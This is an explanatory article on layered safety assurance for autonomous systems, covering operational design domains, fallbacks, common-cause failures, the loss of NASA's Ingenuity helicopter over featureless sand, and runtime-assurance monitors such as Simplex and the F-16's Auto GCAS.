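# Layered assurance of autonomous systems under unexpected operating conditions

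## Operating outside the conditions a system was designed for

Layered assurance is an approach to the safety of autonomous systems in which engineers rely on several protections, and on evidence about each, instead of on one mechanism that must never fail. Autonomous systems, such as driverless taxis, drones, delivery robots and some software agents, choose and carry out actions without a person directing each one. Designers build such a system for a stated range of conditions, but it eventually meets others, such as snow on a route planned for rain, a dead sensor, a power cut or a forged radio signal. Three layers of protection address these situations. Cybersecurity keeps attackers away from the system and its data. Context analysis identifies the conditions the system will meet and what each requires of it. Continuous monitoring checks during operation whether the assumptions behind the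 system's safety still hold.

### Why designers cannot list every condition

The operating conditions of a simple machine are easy to list. Sifakis (2018), in *Autonomous Systems*, compared a thermostat with an automatic train shuttle, a chess-playing robot, a soccer-playing robot and a self-driving car. The thermostat's surroundings are one room and one heater. It reads a temperature, which needs no interpretation, and switches the heater on or off at two fixed values. The chess robot has to extract the position from a camera image and choose among strategies, but the rules of chess don't change. The soccer robot does something similar under time pressure, with moving opponents. The car shares the road with a changing number of other road users, under traffic rules that are hard to formalise.

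Sifakis divided autonomy into five functions: perceiving the surroundings, updating a model of them, choosing among goals, planning, and adapting through learning. Sifakis classed a thermostat as automated but not autonomous because it performs none of these functions. People can take over any of the five, so autonomy comes in degrees.

Marron, Limonad and colleagues (2020), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, gave five reasons why no engineer can predict everything an autonomous system will meet. People will invent new objects after its release. Developers skip unlikely events to save time and money. Customers will use it in places the developers never studied. Attackers look for weaknesses that nobody prepared for. Finally, conditions combine in too many ways for any test programme to cover. Twenty yes-or-no conditions (wet or dry, dark or light, crowded or empty) have 2<sup>20</sup>, or about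 a million, combinations, and thirty have about a billion.

Designers may list an operating condition in too little detail. In *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) give the example of a robot that carries packages around an office. If its designers list "walls" and "doors" without their materials, they will miss that lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, may not detect a translucent wall. Adding materials closes that gap, but each added detail multiplies the combinations until the analysis becomes unmanageable. Hawkins and colleagues consider it impossible to list every scenario for an open setting such as a city street.

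In *Autonomics*, Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019) asked how engineers can assure customers and regulators that a system will behave safely in conditions nobody has yet conceived. For example, they asked whether a robot that parks cars would detect a child left on the back seat or a pet asleep under the vehicle, and what it would do then. They doubted that extra sensors and test cases would be enough, and called for a new engineering foundation. Marron and colleagues later proposed general rules that designers could build in, such as slowing down when the situation makes no sense, probing an unknown object, noticing that an action has failed, and asking a person for help. These rules are sensible, but each depends on the system detecting that something is wrong, so a car whose software has confidently misclassified the scene will not slow down.

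In *Assured Autonomy*, the report of a workshop series in the United States, Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) wanted engineers to verify a system provisionally and keep re-checking their assumptions while it is in use, instead of finishing verification before release. Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, later distinguished robustness, the ability to cope with events that designers foresaw, from resilience, the ability to absorb events they did not foresee.

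### Design envelope and operational design domain

In aviation, a flight envelope specifies at least the combinations of altitude and Mach number (speed relative to that of sound) at which a type of aircraft must work properly (*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, 2023). An autonomous system's design envelope extends this idea to all the internal and external conditions that its designers assumed and tested for. Internal conditions include the state of the battery, sensors and software.

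The operational design domain, or ODD, is the written statement of the external conditions in which a system is meant to operate, such as place, weather, time of day, traffic and infrastructure. The term comes from the field of road vehicles, where the standard SAE J3016 defines it.

Suppose a company builds a delivery robot with a lidar and two cameras. Its operational design domain (ODD) covers the pavements of one district, in daylight, in dry weather or light rain, with mobile-network coverage. The engineers tested it there with every sensor working. If the lidar fails on a dry afternoon, the robot is still inside its ODD because the conditions around it haven't changed, but it has left its design envelope because nobody tested it on cameras alone. If it had snowed, the robot would have been outside both its ODD and its design envelope.

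If the engineers had tested camera-only travel at half speed on wide, quiet pavements, the robot would have stayed inside its envelope after the failure, but with less of the district open to it. Colwell proposed this approach for cars in a University of Waterloo thesis, *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*. The vehicle carries a representation of its ODD and shrinks it to match its remaining capabilities.

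Terms for a system's intended operating conditions vary. Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl (2021), in *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope*, use "operational envelope" for a description that also covers the division of work between people and automation. They reviewed guidelines for approving autonomous ships and found that several did not explicitly address how the design accounts for the ship's own condition. In their view, approval has to cover this because losing one sensor can change what the ship can do. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) notes that the operational design domain (ODD) of a whole system does not always match the range of data used to train a learned component. For example, an airport may be well within a landing system's ODD even if its runway resembles nothing in the training images.

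### Four ways of leaving the envelope

A system can leave its operating envelope when it encounters unfamiliar conditions. Hawkins and colleagues describe a road vehicle that runs into a flash flood, and a farm robot, approved for rain but not snow, that is working when cold rain turns to sleet and then to snow. The flood is difficult because it is sudden, and the sleet because nobody defined when it counts as snow.

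A component may fail, as the delivery robot's lidar did, or the infrastructure around a working machine may fail. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) discusses vehicles that need a mobile network to reach a remote operator. A manufacturer can fit a second modem, but it cannot control the masts or how many other people are using them.

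Finally, someone may attack the system. Topcu and colleagues list altered sensor data, corrupted training data and images made to fool a classifier, as well as the ordinary weaknesses of the underlying software.

Engineers need to distinguish these causes because the evidence about them differs. A supplier can measure how often a sensor fails, and such a failure usually affects one machine. Weather records give some idea of how often it snows, and snow affects every robot in town. A network outage reaches every vehicle on the network at once. Attacks have no stable rate because the attacker picks the time, and a successful method may work on every copy of the product. The causes can also combine, as when a storm cuts the power and the network while covering the cameras with snow.

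### Fallback and the minimal risk condition

A fallback is the action a system takes when it can no longer carry on as planned. It is meant to bring the system to a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is often a stop. SAE J3016 provides for a fallback when the vehicle leaves its ODD (an external condition) and when a failure affects its performance (an internal condition).

Stopping is not always safe. In earlier work, several members of Brettin's team simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on a city street and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They judged this fallback unsafe under their assumptions about braking and reaction times. Landing may be the wrong response for a drone blown out to sea, and a submersible that has sunk too deep should come back up.

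Handing the problem to a person has limits too. In remote assistance, people elsewhere respond to a vehicle's requests or confirm its plans; in remote driving, a person elsewhere drives it. Brettin and colleagues consider an automated car that reaches a construction site outside its operational design domain (ODD) and calls for a remote driver. If the connection drops partway through the site, the driver loses control and the automation is left in a place it was not designed to handle. They therefore propose limiting teleoperation to places where the vehicle can still reach a minimal risk condition by itself, using a system dedicated to that purpose. A driver in the car has the controls within reach but still needs time to take over. Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which people took around 35 seconds to steady the steering after taking over.

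### What each layer needs from the others

Context analysis identifies what a runtime monitor should check. The monitor checks a system's assumptions during operation, but it can only compare current conditions with expectations that somebody has stated. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a car whose ODD sets a maximum rain intensity. The car has a rain sensor for its wipers, so the engineers treat the switch to rapid wiping as the boundary. This is acceptable because rapid wiping starts below the permitted maximum. In another of their examples, a drone may fly in winds below 15 km/h with gusts of up to 20 km/h, and its software uses a simpler limit of 12 km/h. Such margins allow for noisy or late readings. In some designs, known as runtime assurance, the monitor can also pass control to a simpler, better verified controller.

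Monitors show when the safety analysis was wrong. Burton and McDermid want operators to watch systems after release for differences between what the designers predicted and what happens. If the office robot stops ten times at the same glass partition, its engineers have good reason to revisit their list of walls. But a monitor detects only departures that affect something it measures. Burton and McDermid conclude that when neither the system nor its safety analysis contains any information about a condition, the remedy has to come from outside the system.

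Monitoring and context analysis both depend on reliable data, which security protects. Topcu and colleagues call security a necessary condition for assured autonomy because sensor signals and commands must arrive unmodified and on time. An attacker who alters a signal that feeds the controller and the monitor can defeat both at once, and false records would mislead the engineers who later revise the context analysis. Security in turn depends on context analysis to identify which attacks are plausible in a given setting, and on monitoring to detect intrusions.

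The layers can also interfere with each other. Monitoring a fleet and assisting it remotely require a network connection, which also lets attackers reach a vehicle from anywhere in the world. Defensive software competes with other onboard systems for computing power and electricity. A security measure can itself operate outside the conditions it was designed for. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) applies the operational design domain (ODD) to software agents that respond to cyberattacks, because an agent that wrongly takes drastic action may shut down a critical service. The framework authorises an agent to act only within set bounds, and only while people can interrupt its actions, reverse them and reconstruct them afterwards.

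### The arithmetic of layers

The case for layers rests on multiplication. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states it in general form: if layer $i$ misses an attack with probability $m_i$, and the layers fail independently, then the attack gets past all of them with probability $\prod_i m_i$. The same rule holds for accidents. Three independent layers that each miss 1 dangerous case in 100 jointly miss

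$$0.01 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.000001,$$

or 1 in a million. Layers can be quite poor and still produce an impressive total. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) contrasts a single technique that fails 1 time in 100 with a set of techniques that each fail 1 time in 10. With ten of them, all independent, the joint figure is 1 in 10 billion.

Independence carries the whole result. A common-cause failure is one event that defeats several protections, or many vehicles, at once. Suppose that 1 dangerous case in 1,000 defeats all three layers together, while each layer taken alone still misses 1 in 100. In the remaining cases each layer misses about 0.9 per cent, and the joint figure becomes

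$$0.001 + 0.999 \times 0.009^3 \approx 0.0010007,$$

which is about 1 in 1,000. The system is a thousand times worse than the simple product suggested. Making the layers better one by one hardly helps: if engineers cut the separate misses tenfold, the total stays at about 1 in 1,000. Halving the frequency of the shared event roughly halves the total.

Testing each layer separately cannot show whether the layers miss the same cases, because each layer misses 1 case in 100 either way. Engineers have to test the layers together or trace what they share. If all the layers fail together in 1 of every 1,000 dangerous cases, about 3,000 joint trials on such cases would give a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one shared failure, provided the trials resemble the cases that occur in service. That is hard to ensure for conditions nobody thought of, and harder for attacks, because an attacker will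 look for the shared weakness.

Layers can share a component, such as a power supply or a camera that feeds both the planner and its monitor, but they can also share a way of thinking. In a well-known experiment of the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had people separately write programs to the same specification, and found that the programs failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs produced by five coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages, and also found substantial common failure. Three layers built on the same mistaken context analysis would have the same defect, even if their hardware differed. Hawkins and colleagues therefore expect engineers to look for common causes of failure at every stage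 of design.

### Sufficient evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. Hawkins and colleagues require the argument to cover operation outside the defined context as well as inside it. They assume that a definition of "safe enough" has already been agreed, and leave open for whom, for what use, and for how long the evidence must be sufficient.

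Often, someone else decides whether a risk is acceptable for the people exposed to it. A delivery robot's developer, for example, judges what failure rate is tolerable on behalf of pedestrians, who have no say. Topcu and colleagues expect what counts as acceptable assurance to differ between groups and to change as the public learns about benefits and risks.

An assurance argument holds only for the surroundings, faults and threats that it assumes. Evidence from one district is of little use in another with steeper streets or weaker network coverage. Software updates, new objects on the pavement and new methods of attack can each invalidate an assumption that was true at approval. Topcu and colleagues also point out that these systems need proper assurance before anyone deploys them at scale, but that this assurance can be completed only by deploying them at scale. Testing before release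 cannot solve this problem, so regulators have to give permission while part of the evidence is still missing.

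## The Mars helicopter that flew over terrain its camera could not track

NASA's Ingenuity, a 1.8-kilogram helicopter, travelled to Mars under the Perseverance rover and made the first powered, controlled flight on another planet on 19 April 2021. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which built it for NASA, planned a technology demonstration of up to five flights in 30 days over flat, pebbly ground, but Ingenuity kept flying for almost three years. Its 72nd flight, on 18 January 2024, ended in a hard landing on steep, nearly featureless sand, and its rotor blades broke. The most likely cause was the terrain, which the navigation system had not been designed for, rather than an attack or a faulty part. The helicopter had moved onto this terrain over many flights, with its operators' knowledge.

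### How Ingenuity estimated its speed

A radio signal takes several minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so nobody could steer Ingenuity in flight. Operators at JPL sent it a flight plan, which it carried out alone. To do this, it needed a running estimate of its position, velocity and attitude (how it was tilted and which way it faced). *The Ingenuity Mars Helicopter Specified and Analyzed* (2025) describes how the helicopter combined three kinds of measurement to produce this estimate.

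The helicopter's inertial sensors measured acceleration and rotation. The software added up the accelerations to get velocity, then added up the velocities to get position. This method, called dead reckoning, drifts because every small error stays in the sum. A laser altimeter measured height. To correct sideways drift, the software used pictures from a black-and-white camera pointing straight down. It picked out features such as pebbles, found them again in later pictures, and worked out from their shift how the helicopter had moved. A Kalman filter, a standard method that gives more weight to the more reliable measurements, combined the data from all three sources.

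In simplified form, suppose the helicopter flies level at height $h$ over flat ground. If the features below shift by a small angle $\Delta\theta$, in radians, during a time $\Delta t$, its speed over the ground is

$$v \approx \frac{h\,\Delta\theta}{\Delta t}.$$

At 12 metres, a shift of 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) in half a second means a speed of 1.2 metres per second. The real software also had to allow for the helicopter's rotation, which moves the picture too.

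In images of smooth sand, one patch looks much like the next. The software finds few points that it can recognise again, so a false match causes a larger error, and with too few matches the software cannot usefully correct its estimate of the helicopter's motion. The estimate then depends on the inertial sensors and starts to drift.

A moderate sideways drift in flight only puts the helicopter a few metres off course, but at touchdown it can tip the aircraft over, because the legs catch on the ground while the body keeps moving. Accurate velocity estimates for landing were therefore one of the system's main requirements, according to JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024). The permitted sideways speed was about 0.5 metres per second. If the camera's corrections stop 12 seconds before landing, a constant acceleration error of 0.5/12, or about 0.04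 metres per second squared, produces a velocity error of that size by touchdown. Under Martian gravity, misjudging the helicopter's tilt by about 0.6 degrees is enough to cause this acceleration error.

### From flat ground to sand

Ingenuity completed its five planned flights in under three weeks. NASA then used it to scout ahead for the rover over rougher terrain. For flight 9, in July 2021, the team planned a 625-metre shortcut across Séítah, a region of sandy ripples. Håvard Grip, the chief pilot, and Bob Balaram, the chief engineer, explained the danger beforehand in NASA's *We're Going Big for Flight 9*. The software treated the ground in every picture as flat, so slopes could make it misjudge its heading and miss the landing site by tens of metres.

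Grip and Balaram called the risk "significantly elevated". To reduce it, they had the helicopter fly slowly over the difficult early stretches and aimed for the middle of a clear patch 50 metres in radius. They justified going ahead by the robustness Ingenuity had shown on earlier flights and the value of demonstrating something only an aircraft could do. The helicopter landed about 47 metres from the centre, just inside the edge.

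Slopes and featureless ground are separate problems for navigation. A software update in late 2022 improved navigation over uneven terrain and allowed the helicopter to shift its landing point away from hazards. *Structure-Invariant Range-Visual-Inertial Odometry* (2024) describes a navigation method that does not assume flat ground, for a proposed successor that would explore cliffs and craters. Neither the update nor the new method gives the camera features to track over smooth sand.

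The first clear warning about bland ground came on flight 18, in December 2021. The team had chosen a landing area without rocks, since a rock could damage or overturn the helicopter. The pilot Martin Cacan wrote in *Flight 19* that the area had too few features for the vision system to track, so the system issued warnings during the landing. The next flight had to start from the same spot, so the team planned to change the fault-protection settings to keep the helicopter from aborting its climb and landing prematurely. This was a sensible precaution for one take-off, but it changed only how the helicopter reacted to bland ground and did not fix the navigation problem. Flight 19 took off safely in February 2022.

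The choice of landing site on flight 18 was typical. In NASA's *The Long Wait*, Travis Brown, who had succeeded Balaram as chief engineer, described how the team looked for smooth, flat "lily pads" to land on. It also preferred smooth routes because large changes in terrain disturbed the laser altimeter. But smooth ground, which protected the legs and the altimeter, could leave the camera without features to track. An analysis that rated landing sites only by their obstacles would have scored some of the worst ground for navigation highest.

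### The last three flights

On flight 70, on 22 December 2023, Ingenuity crossed the widest stretch of nearly featureless sand it had flown over. The smooth ground led to a "rough landing", according to NASA's *Ingenuity's View of Sand Ripples During Flight 70*. The investigators gave a somewhat different account at a briefing in December 2024, reported by SpaceNews. Brown said the navigation system was beginning to struggle on flight 70 but was still within the experience of earlier flights. On flight 71, in early January 2024, these navigation problems triggered an emergency landing. The helicopter touched down moving sideways at about 2.5 metres per second, five times the design value, then bounced and ploughed through the sand. It did not appear to be damaged.

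The investigators' later account is probably more reliable on which landing was hard, because NASA published its caption on flight 70 within a week of the accident. In both accounts, the operators had a warning from flying over similar ground before the final flight.

The team planned flight 72 as a short vertical hop to find out where the helicopter was and check its systems. It climbed to 12 metres, hovered and took pictures. It began to descend 19 seconds after take-off, and at around 20 seconds the navigation system could no longer find enough features. By 32 seconds the helicopter was on the ground and had stopped communicating. The team regained contact the next day, and pictures that arrived six days after the flight showed the broken blades.

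In the most likely sequence, the helicopter hit the side of a sand ripple while moving quickly sideways. Grip told CBS News in *Lessons learned from Ingenuity Mars helicopter* that it was probably the steepest slope on which Ingenuity had ever landed. The body rotated abruptly to match the slope, and the stiff rotor had to follow almost instantly, which bent the fast-moving blades beyond their design limits. All four snapped about a third of the way from the tip. The damaged rotor then shook so violently that the rest of one blade tore off at the root, and the power the rotor drew cut off communications.

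The team first suspected that the blades had struck the ground. It abandoned that idea because all four had broken at a similar point, which structural analysis confirmed was weak. Flight data directly recorded the shortage of features, but investigators had to infer the sideways speed from marks in the sand and the order of the breakages from the wreckage. Grip said that several scenarios fitted the available data. The blades might have broken just before the final touchdown because of fatigue or unseen damage from the flight 71 landing, which Ingenuity had seemed to survive.

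The full assessment, which JPL announced in December 2024, is now public as a NASA technical report in JPL's open repository. The investigation's recommendations include navigation that can cope with terrain that has few features, and more robust handling of telemetry (the data an aircraft sends back) when something goes wrong. Better telemetry would help investigators as well as designers. With fuller data from the last second of flight 72, investigators might have been able to tell when the blades broke.

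### What the earlier flights were evidence of

Ingenuity was built for five flights and made 71 before the flight on which it was lost. Every flight used the motors, batteries, rotor and computers, so the record is a good deal of evidence that much of the hardware was robust well beyond its design. These parts also lasted through a Martian winter and dust storms. The processors came from mobile phones, and nobody had flown such parts in deep space before. Most of the electronics still worked after the crash.

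Most of the flights did not test the camera's ability to track bland sand, because they passed over pebbles or rocks. The relevant record before flight 72 was much shorter: warnings while landing on flight 18, a safe departure on flight 19, a system that had difficulty on flight 70 and an emergency landing on flight 71. Anyone who had looked at those flights alone would have expected trouble. Even the formal statistics of failure-free operation assume that the next trial resembles the earlier ones.

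Counting flights as successes also hides how close some came to failure. Flight 9 counts as a success, though it nearly missed its landing patch, and so does flight 71 if success means only that the helicopter could fly again. Brown's comment that flight 70 was within past experience points to a related problem. Operators who extend a machine's use gradually tend to compare each flight with the ones before it. The difference is usually small, so the machine's use can move far from the original design without any single step looking reckless.

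For rotor speed, the team had a numerical limit, a margin and a ground test. The thin air of the Martian summer called for a faster rotor, so the team tested it on the ground at 2,800 revolutions per minute before making a 23-second hop at 2,700. The rotor never exceeded 2,700 in flight, according to NASA (2026), and the team planned for blade tips at 0.7 times the speed of sound in still air, to leave room for a gust. The terrain description "flat and pebbly", by contrast, does not specify how few pebbles are too few, and the team could not find out on Mars without flying over such terrain.

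Engineers can gather some of the missing evidence on Earth. Before the mission, they measured the camera method's accuracy in field trials with an engineering model, according to *Profiling Near-Surface Winds on Mars Using Attitude Data from Mars 2020 Ingenuity* (2024). A later NASA project tested new software for featureless ground on dunes in Death Valley and the Mojave Desert, Cosmos Observatory reports. Such tests can measure how tracking gets worse as features become scarce, which can't be learned from successful flights over pebbles.

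### What a monitor could have done

Ingenuity had a form of runtime monitor. Its software warned of missing features, and a fault-protection routine called LAND-NOW could end a flight. The routine first did so on flight 53, in July 2023, after the camera images were no longer synchronized with the inertial measurements. Brown explained in *The Long Wait* that the designers chose this fallback because a helicopter is unstable and has little time to react to a fault, so landing as soon as possible is almost always the best response.

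The fallback, LAND-NOW, also needed checking because the 2022 software update had linked it to the new ability to steer away from hazards. A month before flight 53, engineers discovered that the two could interact in a way that might destroy the helicopter, so they blocked the combination. The emergency landing then worked as intended.

Over the sand ripples, however, the helicopter was losing the velocity estimate it needed to land. On flight 72 it was already descending when its camera ran out of features to track, so an order to land would have changed little. Climbing again and hovering would have given it more time, but it also needed the velocity estimate to hold its position, and its motors were heating up by about one degree Celsius per second. It could have tried to fly to better ground, but its navigation was poor and it might not have reached any. In the terms used for road vehicles,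 it had no reliable way to reach a minimal risk condition from the air.

A simpler backup controller would not have solved this, because it would have lacked the same measurement. An independent velocity sensor might have helped. Some planetary landers carry a radar that measures speed from the change in frequency of its echo, but carrying and powering one would have been hard for a 1.8-kilogram aircraft.

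A monitor could have done more before take-off. It might, for example, have refused any route whose landing area showed too few trackable features in earlier pictures. After flight 71, this rule would have come too late, because Ingenuity was already among the sand ripples. Unless the operators left it there for good, any further flight had to begin over bland sand and probably end on it. The rule would have been more useful before the helicopter entered the sand field, when it could still have turned back and landed on ground its camera could track.

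The mission team had openly accepted such risks. Before the first flight, JPL warned that a crash might end the 30-day demonstration early, and Grip and Balaram defended flight 9 as a high-risk, high-reward attempt. JPL's *The Most Extreme Flights of NASA’s Ingenuity Mars Helicopter (Mars Report)* (2024) describes how the team deliberately pursued speed, distance and altitude records in the helicopter's last months. By then the helicopter had far outlasted its planned mission, a crash could not have hurt anyone, and each flight produced data for the helicopter's successors.

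That argument is a good defence of the decision to keep flying, but it explains flight 72 less well. The flight was a routine check, not a record attempt, and the team ranked the helicopter's safety above both scouting and experiments. A team can also accept a risk without knowing how large it is. JPL could accept losing a helicopter to find the limit of its camera, but an operator flying delivery drones over a town would need to know that limit beforehand.

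## A camera-guided aircraft on the taxiway and the monitor that can overrule it

An aircraft on a taxiway can stop, which Ingenuity could not do over the sand. This makes taxiing convenient for studying runtime assurance, a design in which a monitor can switch control from a complex controller to a simpler, better verified one. Several research groups have studied the same experimental Boeing system, in which a neural network estimates an aircraft's position on the runway from camera pictures. Most of their experiments ran in flight simulators.

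### Steering by the centreline

The camera sits on the wing and points towards the nose. The network uses each picture to estimate the aircraft's cross-track error, which is its sideways distance from the centreline in metres, and its heading error, which is the angle between its direction and the runway's. A conventional controller turns these estimates into steering commands, and the next picture shows how the aircraft has moved. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a 24-layer version of the network called TaxiNet. Other versions have about 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters, and nobody can tell from reading those parameters how the network will respond to a wet runway at dusk.

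In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) searched for failures in a camera-guided taxiing system. They wrote a program that generated varied runway scenes for the simulator X-Plane, and found conditions in which the aircraft strayed from the centreline or left the runway. They confirmed the causes with narrower tests and then retrained the network. Retraining removed several kinds of failure and improved the steering overall, but it deals only with failures that the search has found.

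Mathematical proof would cover more, but it needs a mathematical description of what the camera will see. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) still uses taxiing as a benchmark for this problem. In 2022, researchers replaced the camera with a second neural network that generated artificial runway images. They divided the possible starting positions and headings into a 128 by 128 grid and ran verification software on the combined system. Such a proof holds only for images the second network can generate, so its value depends on how closely they resemble real ones.

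### The Simplex architecture

Runtime assurance starts from the assumption that the network will sometimes be wrong. In its classic form, the Simplex architecture, engineers divide control among four parts:

- The complex controller steers in normal operation. Here it consists of the network and the steering software.
- The backup controller does less, but is simple enough to verify in advance. For taxiing, it might only brake to a stop.
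- The monitor watches the state of the aircraft and, in some designs, the commands that the complex controller is about to give.
- The switching logic decides which controller's commands reach the wheels and brakes.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) points out that the safety argument for such a system does not depend on how the complex controller works. The controller can be a neural network or a person, and engineers can replace it without verifying the safety mechanism again. The paper adds that engineers still need some confidence in the complex controller.

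The hard part is timing. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish states that are acceptable now from states that are safe. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but no controller can stop it in time. Call $S$ the set of states from which the backup can still keep the vehicle out of danger, and $R(x)$ the set of all states that the vehicle could reach from its present state $x$ before the next check, whatever the complex controller commands. The switching rule is then

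$$\text{hand over to the backup if } R(x) \not\subseteq S.$$

The backup takes over whenever the aircraft could, before the next check, reach a state from which the backup can't recover. The reachable set $R(x)$ accounts for the worst commands the complex controller could give, so nobody has to predict what the network will do.

Suppose an aircraft taxis at 10 metres per second towards an obstacle, its brakes take effect 0.5 seconds after the order, and they slow it by 2 metres per second squared. It needs

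$$10 \times 0.5 + \frac{10^2}{2 \times 2} = 5 + 25 = 30 \text{ metres}$$

to stop. A monitor that acts at exactly 30 metres has no margin, and one that checks only once a second may act too late. If a check finds the aircraft 35 metres from the obstacle, it can still stop, but a second later it will be 25 metres away and unable to. The backup therefore has to take over at the first check that finds the aircraft less than 40 metres away. If the complex controller could also accelerate at 1 metre per second squared during that second, the aircraft would cover 10.5 metres and reach 11 metres per second. Assuming it held that speed through the braking delay, it would then need another 35.75 metres, which moves the limit out to about 46 metres. More frequent checks bring it back in.

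On a runway, the nearest danger is often the edge of the pavement. An aircraft that is pointing 5 degrees away from the centreline and brakes in a straight line over 30 metres moves about 2.6 metres sideways. At 20 degrees, it moves about 10 metres. A monitor that measured cross-track error but not heading would act too late at 20 degrees.

Engineers can write a formula for $S$ for an aircraft braking in a straight line, but usually not for more complicated vehicles. For those, software can simulate the backup manoeuvre from the current state at every check. If the simulated vehicle stays clear of danger and ends in a known safe condition, such as standing still, the current state belongs to $S$. Hobbs and colleagues warn that long simulations are more sensitive to errors in the measured starting state. Designers must also decide when the complex controller gets control back. A latched system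 leaves the backup in charge until it meets a stated release condition. An unlatched system returns control as soon as the vehicle is back in the safe set, which could make an aircraft brake and restart repeatedly near the set's boundary.

All of this depends on the monitor having the aircraft's correct position. If it takes that position from the same network that steers the aircraft, a 5-metre error in the network's estimate carries over into the safety check.

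### Collision avoidance on the F-16

The US Air Force has used runtime assurance on F-16 fighters since late 2014, with a human pilot as the complex controller. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. Pilots can override the system.

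Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue in May 2016, when a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. The instructor, flying nearby, called three times for the student to recover. At about the time of the third call, the system took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

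Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), credits it with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and reports that the system can prevent 98 per cent of ground collisions. Both organisations attribute three quarters of F-16 pilot deaths to flying into the ground. The system is still in use. The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) shows technicians servicing its components in March 2026. The rescues are good evidence that the system works when pilots need it, but they do not show how often it pulls up unnecessarily, which the designers tried to limit by starting the recovery at the last instant.

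The F-16's monitor has an easier task than a taxiing monitor would. It only has to detect that the flight path meets the terrain, not that the pilot is unconscious. It uses satellite positioning and a digital terrain database, according to AFRL, and neither depends on what the pilot can see. A forged satellite signal could still mislead it.

A sudden switch of control also has costs, since the pilot or planner loses whatever it was trying to do. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report flight tests of a system that blends the two sets of commands. In simplified form, the aircraft carries out

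$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}},$$

where $\lambda$ is 0 well inside the safe region and rises towards 1 near its boundary. The software finds that boundary by simulating the backup manoeuvre. The team flew 14 test scenarios in five flights on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16, with limits on g-forces, altitude and location. The aircraft stayed within all the limits, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. No learned controller flew in these tests. But the method is meant to contain any command, whatever its source, and a skilled pilot who is trying to break the limits is probably a harder test than a network that makes occasional mistakes.

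### A backup that nobody has verified

Classic Simplex needs a backup controller that engineers have proved safe in advance, and there is no direct way to construct one for vehicles with complicated dynamics. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) removed this requirement by proving safety during operation instead.

At every step, the complex controller proposes a command. The backup, which may itself be a neural network, extends this command into a plan meant to end in a condition that stays safe indefinitely. A verified component, the decision module, then simulates the plan. If the plan is safe throughout, the module stores it and carries out its first command. If the plan is unsafe, or the simulation takes too long, the module discards it and carries out the next command of the stored plan. Safety follows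 by induction, because the vehicle starts with a safe plan and only another safe plan can replace it. Mehmood and colleagues also proved that the complex controller's commands always go through if both controllers and the decision module are good enough. This second proof matters because a decision module could be safe simply by rejecting every command.

In simulations of Black-Box Simplex, F-16s flew towards the centre of a circle, with collision-avoidance networks as the backup. In one case with three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them pass 175 feet apart, while Black-Box Simplex kept them all at least 1,602 feet apart, against a required 1,500. With 15 aircraft, the smallest distance under Black-Box Simplex was 1,500.5 feet. In one case with four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but diverted the aircraft further than necessary, keeping them more than 5,300 feet apart, compared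 with about 1,600 feet under Black-Box Simplex. In another simulation, 12 ground robots crossed a circle, and the decision module fell back on a stored plan 10 times. All the robots arrived without colliding.

This approach requires computing power and an accurate model. Mehmood and colleagues' laptop simulated an F-16 about 55 times faster than real time. If it simulated 15 aircraft one after another, it would cover only about seven seconds of flight for each in the two seconds between decisions, so a large group would need a faster computer. In the F-16 tests, the simulated aircraft behaved as the decision module's model predicted, but a real aircraft on a wet surface might not.

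A taxiing aircraft could use the design easily enough, because its stored plan could be to brake to a stop. But an error in its estimated position would still be a problem, since even a perfect simulation of the plan does not help if it starts five metres from the aircraft's true position.

### Measuring confidence while the aircraft moves

A monitor that has to rely on the camera needs a measure of how reliable each position estimate is. In *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023, first presented in 2019), Asaadi, Denney and Pai tried to predict the network's error from the picture. The network had been trained on simulator pictures taken at noon in clear weather. The researchers ran it on 5,600 pictures from clear and overcast noons and compared its estimates with the true positions in the simulator. They then used 600 of these results to train a Gaussian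 process, a statistical model that predicts an unknown value from similar known cases and gives a larger uncertainty when there are few of them. For each new picture, the model gave an expected error and a standard deviation.

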